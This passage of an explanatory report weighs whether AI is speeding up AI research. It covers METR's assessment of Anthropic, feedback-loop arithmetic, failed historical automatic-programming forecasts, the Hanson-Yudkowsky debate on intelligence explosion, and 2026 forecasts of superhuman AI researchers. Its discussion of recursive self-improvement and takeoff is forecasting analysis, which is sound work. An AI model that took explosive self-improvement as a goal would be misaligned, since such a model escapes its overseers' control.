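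The two percentages also measure somewhat different things. Without AI, Anthropic would have had neither the extra ideas nor a reason to buy chips to test them, so in that sense AI caused the whole gain. If a law had stopped Anthropic from buying the chips, it would have lost only the part of the gain that came from them. Tadepalli is interested in such laws and concludes that the result supports limits on research compute.

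### Discoveries in public

If AI makes research much faster, discoveries should come faster too, and outsiders can count some of them without a company's permission. METR's August 2026 study of discovery rates found a sharp rise in reports of security flaws but no clear acceleration in software optimisation.

The rise in security reports fits what AI companies describe. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, faster than people could fix them.

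Current models may simply be unusually well suited to finding security flaws. Nobody has closely examined an enormous amount of software, and a model can often confirm a flaw by exploiting it. In Cunningham and Shetty's comparison, this software is a tree with plenty of low apples, while a public optimisation contest is one that skilled people have been picking for years.

The steady rate of new optimisation records is weaker evidence against a speedup than it first appears. Each record is harder to set than the last, so keeping up that rate may take more and more research effort, some of which AI may be supplying. The contestants also use public models and modest budgets, while Anthropic's researchers have unreleased models and far more compute. But many areas of AI research have also used up their easiest improvements, so the contest results suggest that the gains METR measured at Anthropic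 may not extend to every part of the field.

### A faster pace is not yet a self-sustaining one

METR's assessment is reasonably good evidence that progress at one company, Anthropic, has sped up, probably with a lot of help from AI. Nobody has shown that the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that the pace would keep rising even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stayed fixed. METR's main estimate compares the average pace in two periods, so it does not show whether the pace was still rising during the second. Anthropic's outside inputs were also growing in both periods.

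A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. Suppose that growth in a company's staff and chips would by itself add 15 index points a year, and that each gain makes research productive enough to produce another gain half as large. The 15 points lead to another 7.5, then 3.75, and so on, for a total of 30 a year, twice what the company would achieve without AI. If the company stops adding staff and chips, nothing starts a new series of gains, and progress gradually dies away.

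If each gain instead led to a slightly larger one, progress would speed up even without new staff or chips. This stronger loop would also double the pace of progress at some point, so a doubled pace isn't enough to tell which kind of loop Anthropic has.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a loop strength of roughly 0.56, compared with 0.5 in the simple example. A loop of that strength would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. So the measured speedup is about what one would expect from a loop well short of sustaining itself. Both numbers are very uncertain, though, and the loop may be getting stronger as models improve.

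Cotra expects the acceleration of AI research to get stronger, and warns that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Testing whether it compounds would require measuring whether the pace rises across several more generations of models, after subtracting the effect of new chips and staff.

The pace is also becoming harder to measure. According to Anthropic, the time horizon of AI models has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. But Claude Mythos Preview could already work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

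Data from inside the companies could partly replace benchmarks. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress and details of its bottlenecks, which would help show how strong the feedback loop is, but Anthropic redacted both.

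## How much should the earlier waves count in a forecast?

People have been forecasting since the 1950s that software would write software, and there are now more software developers than ever. The failure of those forecasts is only weak evidence about whether a feedback loop in AI research can work, because most of them were not about feedback loops.

### What people promised

| Forecast | Kind of promise | What happened |
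|---|---|---|
| IBM's FORTRAN proposal (1954): problems solved for less than half the cost | Cheaper programs | Total costs fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.3 |
| James Martin's *Application Development Without Programmers* (1981) | Fewer programmers | The number of developers kept growing |
| *Maariv* on programming (1987): "a profession with no future" | Fewer programmers | The US had a record 2.5 million developers by February 2026 |
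| Hopper's library (1952): finished programs become parts for more powerful ones | Compounding | It helped with a few later tools, but most programs were too specialised to reuse |
| Backus (1958): better programming tools and machine thinking improve each other | Compounding | The return half of the loop took more than sixty years |
| Good (1965): an intelligence explosion | Compounding | Nobody has yet built the machine it starts from |

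IBM's promise of cheaper programs roughly came true. The forecasts about programmers failed badly, but mostly because customers bought so much more software. If demand had stopped growing in 1960, the same tools might have put most programmers out of work, even if they were no better at improving each other.

Only the compounding forecasts bear directly on feedback loops, and there are few of them. Some early mentions of the idea were not forecasts. For example, the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project listed machine "self-improvement" as a research task, as Bender notes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

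Attempts are better evidence than forecasts. At least five early projects produced something that could help with their own improvement, but none led to self-sustaining, accelerating progress. These were Hopper's library, compilers that compile themselves, Eurisko, autoconstructive evolution, and the computer tools that Douglas Engelbart's group built in the 1960s.

### Five failures or one

Five is a very small sample. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After five failures, it gives the next attempt a 1 in 7 chance, or 14 per cent. The record is also compatible with much better odds, since five projects that each had a 45 per cent chance of taking off would still all fail about one time in twenty.

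Both calculations treat the failures as independent, which they probably weren't. All five projects had very little computing power by today's standards, and none of their programs had broad knowledge of the world. If all five failed for the same reason, they count as one failure, and Laplace's rule gives the next attempt a 1 in 3 chance of success. If language models have since removed that cause of failure, even this figure may be too low.

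But the failures also had separate causes. A compiler that only recompiles itself would stop improving after one round, however fast the computer. The earlier waves should therefore count as somewhere between one and five cases.

The record also leaves out successes, because people stop calling a tool "automatic programming" once everyone uses it. Anyone who counts only the tools that still have that name will miss compilers and SQL, and will underestimate what the field has achieved. The omission matters much less for forecasting feedback loops, because compilers and SQL didn't compound either.

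The choice of cases matters more than any of this arithmetic. Someone could compare AI research with earlier programming tools, with all tools, or with the few inventions that changed the growth rate of the whole economy. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this choice in a long series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself extremely fast.)

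### Hanson on tools that improve tools

Hanson began with tools in general, saying that one tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. These links sometimes form a cycle, where A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the cycle is short and the links are strong, all the tools in it can improve quickly for a while. Such bursts usually end soon, and Hanson counted at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

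Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool that finds an unusually good set of such tools. It keeps the improvements to itself and uses each version to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what could convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

Hanson wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias that the nearest real case he knew of was Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems, including how to build better computer tools. This strategy became known as *bootstrapping*. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Hanson could hardly imagine better conditions for a takeoff, because Engelbart had understood very early what computers could do and had a skilled team that worked on the plan for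 years.

Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. In *Friendly Teams*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that the tools did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. He doubts that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped much. A good tool depends on thousands of small insights and a few big ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Hanson asks why a small group of AI minds should succeed where UberTool would fail.

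Hanson also expected gains to spread. Competitors copy each other, share standards and buy from the same suppliers, so the leader seldom gets far ahead. He thought this explained why farming and industry had produced less lopsided outcomes than some earlier innovations.

### Yudkowsky on minds that stay the same

Yudkowsky's explanation, in a reply on Overcoming Bias, was that Engelbart's improved tools did not improve the minds of the people using them. Suppose Engelbart expects word processing to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimates tenfold how much of their effort goes into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain is 2 per cent, because the computer can't help them think of good sentences and arguments. Inventing a better computer tool takes the same kind of thinking, so very little of the gain carries over to the next tool.

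The feedback loop is weaker still when a company relies on progress made elsewhere. If a company creates 1 per cent of the progress it relies on, making its staff 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart's ideas had spread and that the computer mouse had been adopted worldwide, but he described this as a "broad slow cascade" that became part of ordinary economic growth.

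Yudkowsky thought the same limit applied to all of human history. Discoveries help people make more discoveries, but the human brain that makes them has hardly changed since the invention of farming. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the system that makes the discoveries. He rejected comparisons with farming and industry because neither contained this loop.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares Engelbart's tools and Eurisko to bonds that pay little interest. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond may get another $500 a year, but if they spend the $500, their income never rises again. Someone who instead starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest will double their money about every 18 years.

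Yudkowsky also proposed testing how strong a loop is by suddenly improving the product and seeing how much faster the next improvement arrives. At the time, computing power was doubling about every 18 months, and chip engineers already used computers. He guessed that the next doubling might take 17 months if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, and 19 months if they had computers from ten years in the past. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate modern chip designs on such old machines. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could use many of them together, but admitted he didn't know how much computing the work needed.

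If the engineers are software running on the chips they design, they think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next one takes 9 months, then 4.5, and so on. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky called this scenario unrealistic, mainly because somebody would try to make such engineers smarter as well as faster. He used it to show how engineers who run on computers differ from those who only use them.

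In the comments, Hanson pointed out that a loop in which things help each other need not accelerate. Yudkowsky agreed that whether it does depends on the returns, and that most AIs would not take off. But he thought a self-improving AI would either barely improve or improve explosively, because a gradual takeoff would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. A commenter on Overcoming Bias doubted this, arguing that anyone who keeps working on one subject needs exponentially more resources to keep making progress at the same rate.

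Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that Engelbart's loop had been too weak, but they disagreed about the cause and so drew opposite conclusions about self-improving AI. It would have the same weakness if Hanson was right, but might not if Yudkowsky was.

Another common explanation comes from the computer scientist Alan Kay, quoted in Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013). Kay said that Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and "most people don't want to learn the violin". That helps explain why the public preferred simpler tools, but not why Engelbart's own team, which had learned to use his system, didn't take off.

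### How the arguments have held up

Hanson was right that gains would spread. Google introduced the transformer, and every leading AI company now builds on it. Much of the progress since then has come from many modest improvements, as happened on a small scale in the NanoGPT contest. No lone team has built a self-improving AI in secret. The leading systems come from companies with enormous numbers of chips and customers.

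He did less well on what AI would look like. In 2019 he still expected most of its value to come from many fairly specialised tools, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, but one general model can now write code, run experiments and review other models' work. Muehlhauser also quotes Hanson arguing that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in 60 years of research, to which the transformer is a strong counterexample.

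His explanation of Engelbart's failure may also apply less now. He assumed that a small team could not produce thousands of small insights by itself, but Anthropic's tens of thousands of agents are beginning to resemble a large community inside one company. Companies also try to keep their insights from spreading, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence.

Yudkowsky's point about hidden work has held up very well. On GitHub, AI tools have increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases. He was also right that it matters whether the improver itself can improve. A new model can take over most of the old one's jobs, whereas the brains of Engelbart's researchers stayed the same from year to year.

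The current loop is stronger than the one Yudkowsky imagined at Intel. Using METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, so the progress made in 17 months would have taken about 29 months without AI. Yudkowsky expected a ten-year difference in computers to change the pace at Intel by only about 6 per cent. But the current loop is far weaker than one in which the engineers run on their own chips.

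That puts it in the middle ground he thought unlikely, where AI speeds up research for a while without an explosion. He was describing an AI that redesigns itself completely, and people still do part of the work, so this doesn't refute him. But it suggests that the period before full automation can be longer and more gradual than a choice between flat and explosive progress implies.

### Two forecasts from the same day

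On 10 November 2026, two groups that take AI very seriously published quite different expectations.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They see this as a reason to look for better ways of testing drugs, and criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider both transformative and normal.

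This claim is mainly about the world outside AI companies, where the earlier waves are most useful as a guide. An AI company that wants to change its own research has fewer people to persuade.

Kapoor and colleagues also take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to test for it. They see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. This is good evidence that those agents could not yet replace researchers, but weaker evidence about how much they could speed up research, since an agent can do a lot of useful work for a researcher without being able to write a good paper alone.

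Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this forecast, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

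METR's assessment was their biggest reason for the change. They filtered their existing model's simulated futures, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median arrival date in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the date moved later because the acceleration looked less sudden. Several simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

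A forecast that changes this much because of one assessment depends heavily on that assessment being right. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speedup by November. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 simulated futures contain the speedup, and that METR would detect it in all 40 but would also report it by mistake in a tenth of the other 960. METR would then make 96 false reports and 40 true ones, so someone who trusted the August model should still doubt METR's figure. Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that their model had been wrong, though they could not say exactly why.

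### Too fast and too slow

Forecasters have recently made mistakes in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled some reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025. Under those arguments, models might have completed eight-hour tasks half the time by that August, but they did not get that far. The time horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically, so progress was only about 1.5 times faster.

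In April 2026, by contrast, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that progress in coding had been faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts hardly moved in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Less than three months later, METR's figure surprised them. Greenblatt probably underestimated the 2026 speedup as well.

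The group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), treated 2027 as the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though its authors' middle estimates were somewhat later. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of research is now five months ahead of that scenario.

Someone who expected AI to disappoint because earlier tools had would have forecast fairly well in 2025 and badly in 2026. The results from those two years don't test whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

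### Why more data may not settle it

The experts at the July 2025 workshop organised by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also disagreed. Toner and colleagues write that new data might not help, because each side could explain away evidence that seemed to contradict its view. If a model is bad at using a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software and expect a quick fix. If AI takes over more research tasks, the second group expects further acceleration, but the first group replies that AI is doing the easy tasks and will soon reach the hard ones.

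Besides the explosion and the fizzle, the workshop discussed two scenarios in which people stay central. In one, AI never learns certain tasks, and those tasks limit the speed of the whole process, as Amdahl's law predicts. In the other, the "expanding pie", progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so research could move very fast and still need people.

Some observations could help separate these scenarios:

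- **The kinds of work people do.** If researchers keep having to take on new tasks that AI can't do, that supports the expanding pie.
- **Progress towards harder work.** The workshop ranked research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, up to strategy and leadership. If AI moves quickly from one level to the next, full automation is more likely to be near. As of January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels.
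- **Who designs the experiments.** A company that gives more of its computing power to experiments designed by AI is showing that it trusts AI's research judgement.
- **The pace of research itself.** Companies can measure how quickly new methods reduce the computing power needed for a fixed result.

Most of this information is inside companies. Anthropic now publishes some of it, such as the share of research that Claude leads. But the workshop's problem remains, because a share of 26 per cent could reflect rapid growth from zero or just mean that Claude leads the easiest quarter of the work.

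### Weighing history against measurements

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the old failures should matter. They multiply the odds of a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone starts with even odds that AI research can sustain its own acceleration. If it can, each of the five early projects had a 30 per cent chance of taking off. If it can't, they had no chance. The probability of five independent failures is then 0.7⁵, or 0.17, in the first case and 1 in the second. The odds fall to 0.17 to 1, a 14 per cent chance. If all five failures had a single cause, the odds fall only to 0.7 to 1, a 41 per cent chance.

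The next table adds direct measurements. A "weak" measurement is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and a "strong" one is 4 times as likely. All these numbers are invented.

| How the five failures count | No measurement | One weak | One strong | Three strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 60% | 80% | 98% |
| As one failure | 41% | 51% | 74% | 98% |
| As five failures | 14% | 20% | 40% | 91% |

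The weight a forecaster gives the earlier waves still changes the forecast by 40 percentage points after one weak measurement, but it hardly matters after three strong ones. Measurements that pointed the other way would also bring the forecasts together, near zero.

METR's assessment is strong evidence on whether AI is speeding up research at all, and the history of compilers adds little to it. But the assessment is weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because a feedback loop well short of that threshold could also double the pace of research. The earlier waves should therefore still lower a forecast of an explosion somewhat. Strong evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would be a pace that keeps rising after allowing for new chips and staff.

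METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and several of Lifland and colleagues' methods use data from the same company. If something unusual about Anthropic explains the speedup, those methods could all be wrong for the same reason, so they should not count as several independent measurements.
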